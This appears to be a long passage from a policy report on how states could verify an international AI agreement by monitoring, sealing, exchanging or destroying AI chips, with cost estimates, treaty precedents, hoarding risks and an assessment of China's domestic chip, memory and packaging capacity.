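| Exchange | New covered chips | Never, if inspectors see the old ones destroyed | The old chips are gone and the new ones are covered |
| Destruction | The chips' full value | Never | These particular chips no longer exist |

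### Switching chips off or sealing them away

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to switch chips off. The owner can disconnect a whole data center from the grid and its backup generators, which also stops any ordinary computing in the building. Other states could confirm the shutdown from the data center's power draw or perhaps with thermal cameras. Alternatively, the owner can unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors can check them in person or by camera.

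Power meters are more reliable for checking that a site is switched off than for monitoring a working data center, where the owner can hide extra computation within the energy use of declared work. A site that is switched off needs power only for things like lighting and security. Running sixteen H100s there would add about 19 kilowatts, including their share of the power used by the site's other equipment.

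The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires hardware to be powered off if the technical body decides that it can't verify what the hardware is doing. Inspectors or approved devices must then continually confirm that the hardware stays off. But the chips remain in their racks, so a state that openly withdrew from the agreement could have them running again within hours.

Sealed storage would give other states more warning. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains how the IAEA stores nuclear material in containers that reveal tampering, or keeps it under video surveillance. If the seals and cameras show that nobody has touched the material, inspectors don't need to count it again. A state that broke the seals on stored chips would still have to reinstall the chips, which could take weeks or months.

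Storage makes most sense if a retrofit is expected. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms secure enough to use against states that cheat covertly. They think retrofitting could take another one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. After three to seven years in storage, many chips would be too outdated to be worth retrofitting.

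### Exchanging old chips for covered ones

Aarne and Petrie propose that governments take a census of existing chips, then recall some and retrofit them with flexHEG protections. Owners of chips that can't be retrofitted could receive covered chips in exchange. Baker and colleagues warn that making on-chip verification secure might require replacing millions of chips.

Chips would have to be exchanged by computing power rather than one for one, because someone who traded in an H20 for a chip as fast as a Blackwell would get about 17 times as much computing power. Replacing 1 million H100e would take about 400,000 chips as fast as a Blackwell, or about 8% of the computing power sold in 2025. Replacing all 20 million H100e sold by the end of that year would take about 18 months of production at the 2025 rate.

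Inspectors would also need to see the old chips destroyed before the owner received the new ones, or the owner would temporarily have both. For an exchange with China, the United States would have to relax its export controls for covered chips, or China would have to make the replacements itself under inspection.

### Destroying a chip under inspection

Scher and colleagues' draft bars states from destroying AI chips, even broken ones, without oversight. It also bans salvaging or reselling components without permission. Negotiators would still have to write the annex that sets out the method of destruction, but the main steps are fairly clear.

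Inspectors would start in the data center, with the chips still in their racks. They would check each chip's serial number and secret key, as in an ordinary inspection.

Next, inspectors would disconnect the server from outside networks and test the chip's speed and memory. Without this test, a state could hand over replicas or broken chips and keep the working ones. The test would be hard to cheat because a fake that matched an H100's speed and memory would be about as useful as a real one. Broken chips would fail, but inspectors should destroy them too, since someone might repair them. If far more chips were broken than normal wear would explain, inspectors would need to ask what had happened to the working ones.

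The inspectors would then seal the servers and accompany them to the place of destruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that a state could divert chips at this stage and falsely report melting them. It suggests having inspectors watch the destruction and installing cameras that run unattended. Another option is to store the chips until they are obsolete and then destroy them, so that diverting them would gain the state little.

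The processor and every memory stack must be destroyed, for instance by shredding or melting. Inspectors would check the debris and search anything leaving the building. The technical body would then certify the destruction and remove the serial numbers from the register.

To destroy 1 million chips in a year, the facilities would have to process about 2,740 a day, or roughly 340 eight-chip servers.

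### Why the memory must be destroyed too

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that an AI chip consists of separable parts: the processor, the memory, and the interposer that connects them. It warns that an attacker might take a chip apart and reassemble it. If inspectors destroyed only the processor, the owner might be able to reuse the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a new chip without a hardware-enabled mechanism.

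Few firms make HBM, so a state that can manufacture processors may still lack enough memory for them. One million H100s contain 80 million gigabytes of HBM, enough to equip 1 million new chips with the same amount each. Removing the memory stacks might damage many of them, and it is unclear whether anyone could do it on this scale. But shredding the memory along with the processor would cost little extra, so negotiators don't need to settle first whether the stacks can be salvaged.

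### How the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. Each side declared the locations and dimensions of its missiles so that inspectors could recognize them. The inspectors confirmed the type and number of missiles, watched the other side burn, crush or blow them up, and signed a report. The two countries eliminated more than 2,600 missiles within the three years the treaty allowed, an average of between two and three a day.

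The treaty let each side remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile. Negotiators could accept this because the treaty limited missiles, not warheads. A similar exemption for memory would be more dangerous in an agreement on chips, because memory may be the hardest part for a state to replace.

The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites, and inspections continued after the missiles were gone. Teams of up to 30 monitors lived near missile assembly plants and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are much smaller, so inspectors at a destruction facility would have to search every bag and box.

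START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, took longer to carry out. It entered into force in 1994, and the two sides reached its final limits in 2001. That year, Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile. An agreement on chips could avoid a similar dispute by listing every part that must be destroyed.

### What it would cost to retire 1 million H100e

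The cost depends mainly on how governments compensate owners. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by the hardware disposal company HOBI, reports resale prices of $15,000 to $20,000 for H100-class chips. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $40,555 per chip for new servers of that generation, and $68,035 for Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's upgraded Blackwell chip.

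Rental prices offer a way to estimate the value of lost use. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 an hour from October 2026. At that price, an H100 rented out all year would earn about $24,000, before electricity, staff and other costs.

Monitoring equipment for a site like Colossus 1, which has about 200,000 chips, would cost about $230 million by the highest estimates. Five such sites would need $1.15 billion of equipment. If daily memory wipes also took up 3% of the chips' time, the owners would lose up to $720 million of rental income a year.

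| Choice for 1 million H100s | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Destroy them and pay the resale price | $15 billion to $20 billion |
| Destroy them and pay the price of new H100s | $41 billion |
| Exchange them for 400,000 chips at the Blackwell Ultra price | $27 billion |
| Switch them off or store them | Up to $24 billion a year in lost rental income |
| Monitor them | $1.15 billion, plus up to $720 million a year |

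Adding the resale price to the lost rental income would count the same value twice, because a buyer pays for a chip's future use. The monitoring figure leaves out inspectors and the trusted cluster that reruns some of the work. Those would have to cost about $2.7 billion a year for four years before monitoring became as expensive as destroying the chips, valued at the lowest resale price. Retiring chips is therefore worth the cost only where monitoring wouldn't work.

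An agreement could change resale prices a lot. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a glut of used chips would push prices down. An owner who tried to sell 1 million chips at once would get less than today's price for them. A government that bought 1 million chips to destroy them would push prices up by making the remaining chips scarcer. Demand for old chips is already strong. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 rentals rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

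Old chips are especially valuable in China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price on the black market, to as much as $82,000. If each server holds eight chips, that is about $10,000 per chip. An A100 has slightly less than a third of an H100's speed, so retiring enough A100s to equal 1 million H100s would cost about $33 billion at that price. An official assigned to destroy such chips could make a lot of money by selling them instead. Paying owners close to the market price would reduce their temptation to do the same.

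The two countries would also have to agree on how much each should give up. If each destroyed chips equivalent to 1 million H100s, China would lose roughly as much computing power as its companies officially owned at the end of 2025, while the five largest American owners would lose about 7% of theirs. Destroying equal percentages would preserve the American lead, which China might not accept either.

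### The problem of undeclared chips

Destroying declared chips does not show whether a state has undeclared ones. A state could publicly shred 1 million H100s and keep 10,000 others in a hidden building, enough to break the draft agreement's training limit. Destroying chips could also make the hidden ones more valuable, because other states would have fewer chips with which to respond.

One reply is that destruction addresses a different danger, that of a state openly leaving the agreement. A state that has destroyed its uncovered chips can't reuse them after it leaves, so it has to rely on hidden chips or make new ones. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding could take a decade or more if states also dismantled the chip supply chain. They still prefer monitoring, because destruction would also end the chips' safe uses.

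The history of the INF Treaty supports this reply. Russia later developed a new missile that violated the treaty, and the United States didn't accuse it until about five years after that work began. But another five years later, US officials reportedly said that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth as many intermediate-range missiles as the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Destroying the old missiles hadn't prevented cheating, but it meant that Russia had to start again from a small number. Chips are a harder case, because even a small number could exceed a low compute threshold.

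Destruction can also make hidden chips easier to recognize. If a state has agreed to destroy every chip of a certain model, any working one that inspectors find is a violation, and the state can't claim it came from a permitted site. But inspectors still have to find it, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could conclusively prove that a government has no secret data centers. They do think a census could reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to about the level available from other minor sources, such as gaming chips.

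The order of the steps therefore matters. States could switch off or seal their unmonitorable chips as soon as the agreement began, while inspectors checked the first declarations. If the inspectors found that one side had hidden a large stock, the other could take its own chips out of storage, which would be impossible if it had already destroyed them.

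## Chips and components stockpiled before an agreement

Inspectors can monitor, seal or destroy the old chips they know about. A government that expects an agreement therefore has a reason to buy extra chips beforehand and leave them off its declaration.

### Why negotiations encourage hoarding

Talks give buyers advance notice of limits. Chips bought during the talks are useful if the talks fail, and even more valuable if they succeed and the chips stay undeclared, because the other side has accepted limits on its own chips. A small stockpile is also cheap for a government. At recent resale prices, 10,000 H100s would cost $150 million to $200 million, and they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over a day.

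A government that doesn't plan to cheat might still hoard chips as insurance against cheating by the other side. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Buyers have stockpiled components when they had advance notice of export controls. Officials and the press had discussed controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for months before the United States announced them on December 2, 2024, and sellers then had until December 31 to comply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in those four weeks.

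Expecting a control can be enough to make a company stockpile. CXMT, China's main memory maker, expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist and bought years' worth of factory tools in 2024. By September 2025 the United States still hadn't listed it. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make such tools, often match American controls six months late or not at all. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese companies rush to order during the delay, and that Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery.

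### What a state can hoard

| Item | What the hoarder still needs | Who has records of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Servers, power and a building | Chip designers, server makers, distributors |
| Dies | HBM and a packaging plant | TSMC or another chip factory |
| HBM | Dies and a packaging plant | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron |
| Factory equipment | A factory, trained staff and spare parts | Toolmakers, mainly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands |

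Sales data roughly limit how many finished chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's ownership data and subtract those whose owner is known or probably traceable. About a million remain, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That ceiling doesn't cover dies and memory not yet assembled into chips. These parts are small and need no electricity in storage. But they can't compute until a plant packages them together, so the scarcer part limits how many chips a hoarder can make.

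Chipmaking equipment takes longest to turn into computing power, but it can keep producing chips for years. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

### How Huawei built up its stock

The best-documented stockpile is Huawei's. It includes dies that TSMC made in violation of US export controls and memory, most of which Chinese buyers acquired before controls took effect.

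The dies came to light when the analysis firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made the processor in a finished product, Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that a Chinese company, Sophgo, had ordered a very similar chip from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any direct business links with Huawei. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company and estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through it in 2024.

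There are two main estimates of how many dies Huawei received. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that there were more than 2 million. Its sources were government officials, whom Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* identifies as Taiwanese. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. The difference of 900,000 dies would make 450,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. At about 0.8 H100e per chip, that is about 360,000 H100e. TSMC's records could show which estimate is closer.

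Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. They also allege that after the deadline two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, sent China more HBM by attaching it to chips that didn't work. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, with the computing power of about 1.3 million H100s. That is more computing power than Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

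Forecasts of how long the stock would last vary. CSIS thought Huawei had enough memory for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year and the TSMC dies within nine months.

Epoch AI later calculated that some memory was left at the start of 2026. It assumed that each stack held 16 gigabytes (GB), that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, and that 20% of the memory was lost to failures in packaging:

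Huawei's share = 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB

used by the end of 2025 = (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

The remaining 45 million GB or so of stockpiled memory would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. It expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

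The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the memory. The first figure, 280,000 chips, would fall to about 150,000 if Huawei got 70% of the stacks and rise to about 410,000 if it got 90%.

Huawei was building chips to sell, so it had good reason to use its parts quickly, whereas a government preparing to break an agreement would keep them. If China had set aside 5% of the 13 million stacks, it could still make about 81,000 910Cs, or 64,000 H100e, and none of these estimates is precise enough to reveal a reserve that small. TechInsights could identify the TSMC dies only because Huawei had put them in products that outside analysts could take apart, which they could not do with dies kept in a warehouse.

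### How a hoard loses value

Chips eventually fail. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed 7% of the computing power of all the Nvidia chips then installed, or up to 27% on pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

The five-year figure is a midpoint between two very different failure rates. The Titan supercomputer's 18,688 Nvidia chips ran for an average of 2.9 years between failures. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s had 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, which implies about nine years between failures for each chip. Technicians could repair some of these faults, so the chips' full lifetimes were probably longer.

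The 7% loss is also low because the world's stock of chips was growing so fast that most of them were new. In a stockpile with no additions, all the chips get older together. On Epoch AI's central assumption, 98% of the chips in such a stockpile would still work after two years, 91% after three, 75% after four and 50% after five.

Newer evidence on how long AI chips last is mixed. Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the chips in the best-cooled part of Titan survived three years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor.

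Such repairs would be difficult at a hidden site. Its operators couldn't return a chip to Nvidia without revealing that they had it, so they would have to take parts from their other machines. Large clusters also need spare chips to keep working while some are out of service. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error data from one system to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity.

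Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100s when it signs an agreement and waits five years before using them. The table shows how long the surviving chips would take to reach two possible limits if each performed 10^15 useful operations per second. These times don't account for spares or failures during the training run.

| Assumption about failures | Chips working after five years | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
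|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% of chips a year, as at one American supercomputing center | 97,800 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| Average life of five years | 50,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| Average life of three years | 9,100 | 31 hours | 127 days |
| 5% a month, with no repairs | 4,600 | 60 hours | 252 days |

Even in the worst case, the stockpiled chips could exceed the lower limit in under three days. Ageing matters more at the higher limit, because a run of several months gives other states time to find the site. These failure rates come from machines in use, and chips kept switched off for five years would probably last better.

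If the world's computing power started at 50 million H100e and doubled every year, the hoard's share would fall from 0.2% to about 0.003% on the five-year assumption. But Scher and colleagues point out that the absolute number also matters, as it does with legacy chips.

Stockpiled chips also fall behind the frontier as better chips appear. Among the five chip designs that Epoch AI studied from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time from release to last use in training a frontier model was 3.9 years. A hoarder might therefore be unable to match the best models after five years.

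Electricity costs matter less to a state than to a company. Princeton CITP points out that a company with limited power may replace working chips because newer ones earn more from the same electricity. A government breaking an agreement doesn't need to make a profit, but it does need to avoid detection. Goedecke cites figures suggesting that an Nvidia B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power. A100s would therefore need 2.5 times as much power for the same work, which would make the site easier to notice.

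Stored parts can also become incompatible with newer designs. Huawei's old memory doesn't suit its Ascend 950DT, which needs faster, higher-capacity stacks, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use the old memory to make more 910Cs instead. A state that stockpiled parts would also have to preserve its ability to make the older chips that use them.

### Ways to discourage hoarding

Negotiators could backdate the rules by requiring each state to account for every chip, die and memory stack it had received since a cut-off date before the talks began. Buying during the talks would then bring no legal advantage, though a state could still lie about what it had bought.

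The cut-off would have to come before buyers expected an agreement. A cut-off of December 2, 2024 would have covered the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in the following month, but probably not most of Samsung's other 4.4 million. Suppliers would need to hand over old sales records, including those of their distributors. Before announcing any talks, governments could order them to preserve these records. Preserving them would cost little even if the talks failed.

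Registering chips early would create better records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a chip registry that owners would update at every sale. In the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would begin tracking chips and making limited declarations well before they accepted binding limits. But announcing a registry could set off a rush to buy chips before it opened.

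Suppliers would have to record serial numbers and identify the final customer. Identifying the customer is harder, since TSMC's records would have listed Sophgo as the buyer, not Huawei. Inspectors could partly solve this problem by comparing sales of parts with the number of finished chips. If Samsung sold 1.6 million memory stacks and only 150,000 910C chips appeared, those chips would contain 1.2 million stacks, leaving 400,000 unaccounted for. But if 20% of the memory was lost in packaging, the plant would have used 1.5 million stacks, and only 100,000 would be missing. The packaging company would therefore need to share its failure rates and keep its rejects for inspection.

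Purchase limits during the talks would directly restrict stockpiling. Suppliers would have to refuse orders above an agreed level, and their governments would have to impose the limits on the same day. Otherwise buyers would turn to whichever country acted last, as they have with factory tools. Samsung and other suppliers would lose sales and might want compensation.

A cap on purchases would be difficult to set in a growing market. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cap at the previous year's level would cut expected purchases by 60%, while a looser cap would leave room to hoard. American hoarding would be especially hard to distinguish from normal business. If American companies bought 70% of the roughly 13 million H100e sold in 2025, they could have diverted 1% of their purchases, without placing any unusual orders, and built a hidden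 stock of about 90,000 H100e.

An amnesty would help with chips that a state had already hidden. The state could declare them without penalty for a fixed period after signing. This would give a new government, or one that had come to trust the agreement, a safe way to correct a false declaration. The amnesty could also cover companies that held smuggled chips, if the United States agreed not to prosecute them.

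Under an amnesty for late declarations, a state might keep its stockpile hidden and declare it only when inspectors were about to find it. To prevent this, the amnesty could exclude any site that inspectors had already asked about and end before the first full round of inspections. Inspectors would also need supplier records to check that a late declaration was complete, because a state might admit to 20,000 chips to hide another 80,000. Unless the amnesty also protected distributors who had broken export controls, they might destroy those records.

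A cut-off date backed by supplier records is the best place to start, because governments can preserve the records without the stockpiler's consent. It works best for parts that cross a border. When a Chinese factory supplies Huawei, or an American designer supplies an American cloud company, a single government has authority over both buyer and seller and could tell them to falsify their records.

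## How many AI chips China can make on its own

Foreign suppliers' records don't cover chips that a country makes and uses at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of about 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. But at that rate Huawei would make an average of about 2,400 H100e a day, and one day's chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about five days.

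China is therefore a long way from matching American chip companies, but it already makes far more chips than it would need to break a strict agreement. Many of the 1.5 million Ascends contain foreign memory, so the number China could make without imports depends on what it can do at each step of production.

### Printing the processor dies

Most Chinese AI chips start at SMIC, which makes chips that other firms design. It is China's only such manufacturer with a 7-nanometer (nm)-class process, as James reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

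Factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that they later cut into dies. TSMC uses ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest patterns, but export controls prevent China from buying them. SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have a longer wavelength and can't print such fine lines in one exposure. It splits each pattern across several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. The extra exposures take machine time, so SMIC makes fewer wafers. More of its dies also fail, because the exposures have to line up with one another.

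SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5 to 7 nm until at least the end of the decade. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a US House committee that SMIC had begun testing a Chinese DUV lithography machine and that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably still years away.

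The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random across a wafer, then

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimeter and *A* is the area of the die. Large dies suffer most, because a single defect can ruin a whole die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimeters. If 70% of these work, the same defect density gives a yield of only 12% for a die of 800 square millimeters.

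By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for the 665-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimeter dies in its newer Ascend 950. The 70% is an assumption, but the results look realistic. *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Bloomberg report that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, gets a yield of about 20% on its largest dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies to raise its yield. A wafer of the smaller dies would contain about twice as much working silicon as a wafer of the larger ones.

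### Whether SMIC has enough capacity

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative.

A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them work, which is enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 3,600 wafers a month. If SMIC also made all the larger dies for that year's 910Cs, it would need another 5,000 a month. The total is about 14% of 60,000 wafers a month, so processor dies should not be what limits Huawei.

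Chan disagrees and calls advanced manufacturing capacity China's main bottleneck in the near term. Chan's testimony cites a *Nikkei* report that SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to increase their advanced production from 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. Chan gives the 20,000 as a yearly figure, but a monthly figure would be closer to other estimates. At 25 chips per wafer, 20,000 wafers a year would make 500,000 Ascend 950s, and Chan would be right, but with 20,000 wafers a month the factories could make 6 million chips a year.

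AI chips also compete with other products for SMIC's wafers. James reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes many customers competing for it. Phone processors are often better business for SMIC because their smaller dies have higher yields. SMIC also can't expand quickly. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Che and Baptista, 2026) reports that some of SMIC's equipment orders take more than 24 months to arrive.

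These are commercial limits, and China's government could override some of them, for example by ordering SMIC to make fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues point out that the phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi still buy processors from TSMC, so Chinese consumers would not run out of phones. Patel and colleagues also cite reports that Huawei's own factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

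### Making high-bandwidth memory

Memory production is harder to redirect. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer thins ordinary memory dies, stacks them and connects them with vertical wires. CXMT has plenty of experience making ordinary memory but little experience stacking it.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

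Much of this silicon goes to waste. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of the memory dies work, and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

Taller stacks are harder to make. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has the same independent chance of success, a 70% yield means about 96% of layers succeed. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work. The true figure may be lower, because cracking, warping and heat get worse as stacks grow.

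Recent news supports these estimates. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) reported on October 28 that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, a more advanced type, within two months. Two people familiar with the plans put its yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. One said that in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

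CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry with HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary memory stores more than three times as much data as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary memory also has a higher profit margin. CXMT's plans for the money from its stock market listing don't mention HBM. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, about seven times the figure a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026).

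A government preparing to break an agreement could ignore profit, and Wang and colleagues already expect official pressure to move CXMT toward HBM. But an order from Beijing would not raise the yield or supply missing equipment. As of 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, CXMT had not installed the tools to convert its ordinary production lines to HBM. Three Chinese companies are now developing machines to assemble HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

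### Using slower memory instead

Huawei's main workaround is the Ascend 950PR, a chip that doesn't need HBM. It has the same processor dies as the Ascend 950DT, but its memory moves only 1.6 terabytes (TB) a second, compared with 4 TB for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

Slow memory matters less when a chatbot reads a prompt than when it writes an answer. The chip processes many words of the prompt at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. To write the answer, it has to fetch the model's parameters again for every word or part of a word, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts.

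A 950PR might be more useful for a forbidden training run than its slow memory suggests. Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for running leading models at large scale and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. But in the basic form of training, a model processes large batches of existing text, which is more like reading than writing. Inspectors should therefore not exempt the 950PR just because it lacks HBM.

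### Packaging the parts

A packaging plant mounts the processor dies and memory on the interposer that connects them. A failed package can waste working processor dies and memory stacks. If 20% of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, and the memory yield is 25%, only about a fifth of the silicon that CXMT processes for HBM ends up in a working AI chip.

Sources disagree about how well China can package AI chips. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done it for decades. Tom's Hardware says China still can't do the advanced packaging that TSMC uses for Nvidia's chips. They could both be right, because China's long experience is mostly with simpler packages.

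Packaging will matter more as Huawei's designs grow. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed in each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain by late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from larger dies, which have lower yields, or from more dies per package, which create more chances for packaging errors. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) treats die yield and advanced packaging as central to whether China can do without Nvidia.

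### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, roughly half as many as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei tries to make up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips at full speed. Huawei already sells a system with 384 chips, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the last quarter of 2026, would link 8,192.

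The larger number is partly misleading. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. A SuperPoD has 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group and eight groups in total. Chips in different groups share connections, which can become congested. Each chip can send 1 TB a second into the network, but Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much of this reaches a distant chip. The system should work best when its software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

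Even so, one SuperPoD would equal about 4,100 H100e. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. Huawei would therefore be selling a standard product large enough to break the researchers' draft treaty.

The systems may also depend on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and data center processors. If Huawei lost that source and used up any stockpile, SMIC would have to make these parts too, leaving fewer wafers for Ascend chips.

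### The software problem

Developers need software that divides the work among chips and keeps them busy. Most AI developers know Nvidia's software, CUDA, well. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

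H100e measures only peak speed, so it probably overstates what Ascends can do in practice. That gap may shrink as Huawei's CANN software improves. Chinese developers are short of Nvidia chips, so they have a strong reason to find and report CANN's faults, and Huawei has released many of CANN's components for others to improve. The 950 can also run programs written in a style closer to CUDA's.

Verifiers can't rely much on poor software to prevent a forbidden training run. If Ascends ran at half the efficiency of H100s, the run would take twice as long. DeepSeek's failure shows that software problems can be worse than that, but a state can work on them in secret without buying or making anything that inspectors could count.

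### Huawei's production in 2026

Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below converts Epoch AI's figures to computing power, at about 0.5 H100e for each Ascend 950 and 0.8 for each 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
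| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with Chinese memory account for about 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), or 57% of the total. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) account for only 120,000 H100e, about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of Chinese HBM from Wang and colleagues' figures for the wafers that CXMT devotes to it. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the HBM from XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much. It also adjusts for timing, because the wafer figures describe capacity at the end of each year, which is higher than the year's average, and because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. These two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

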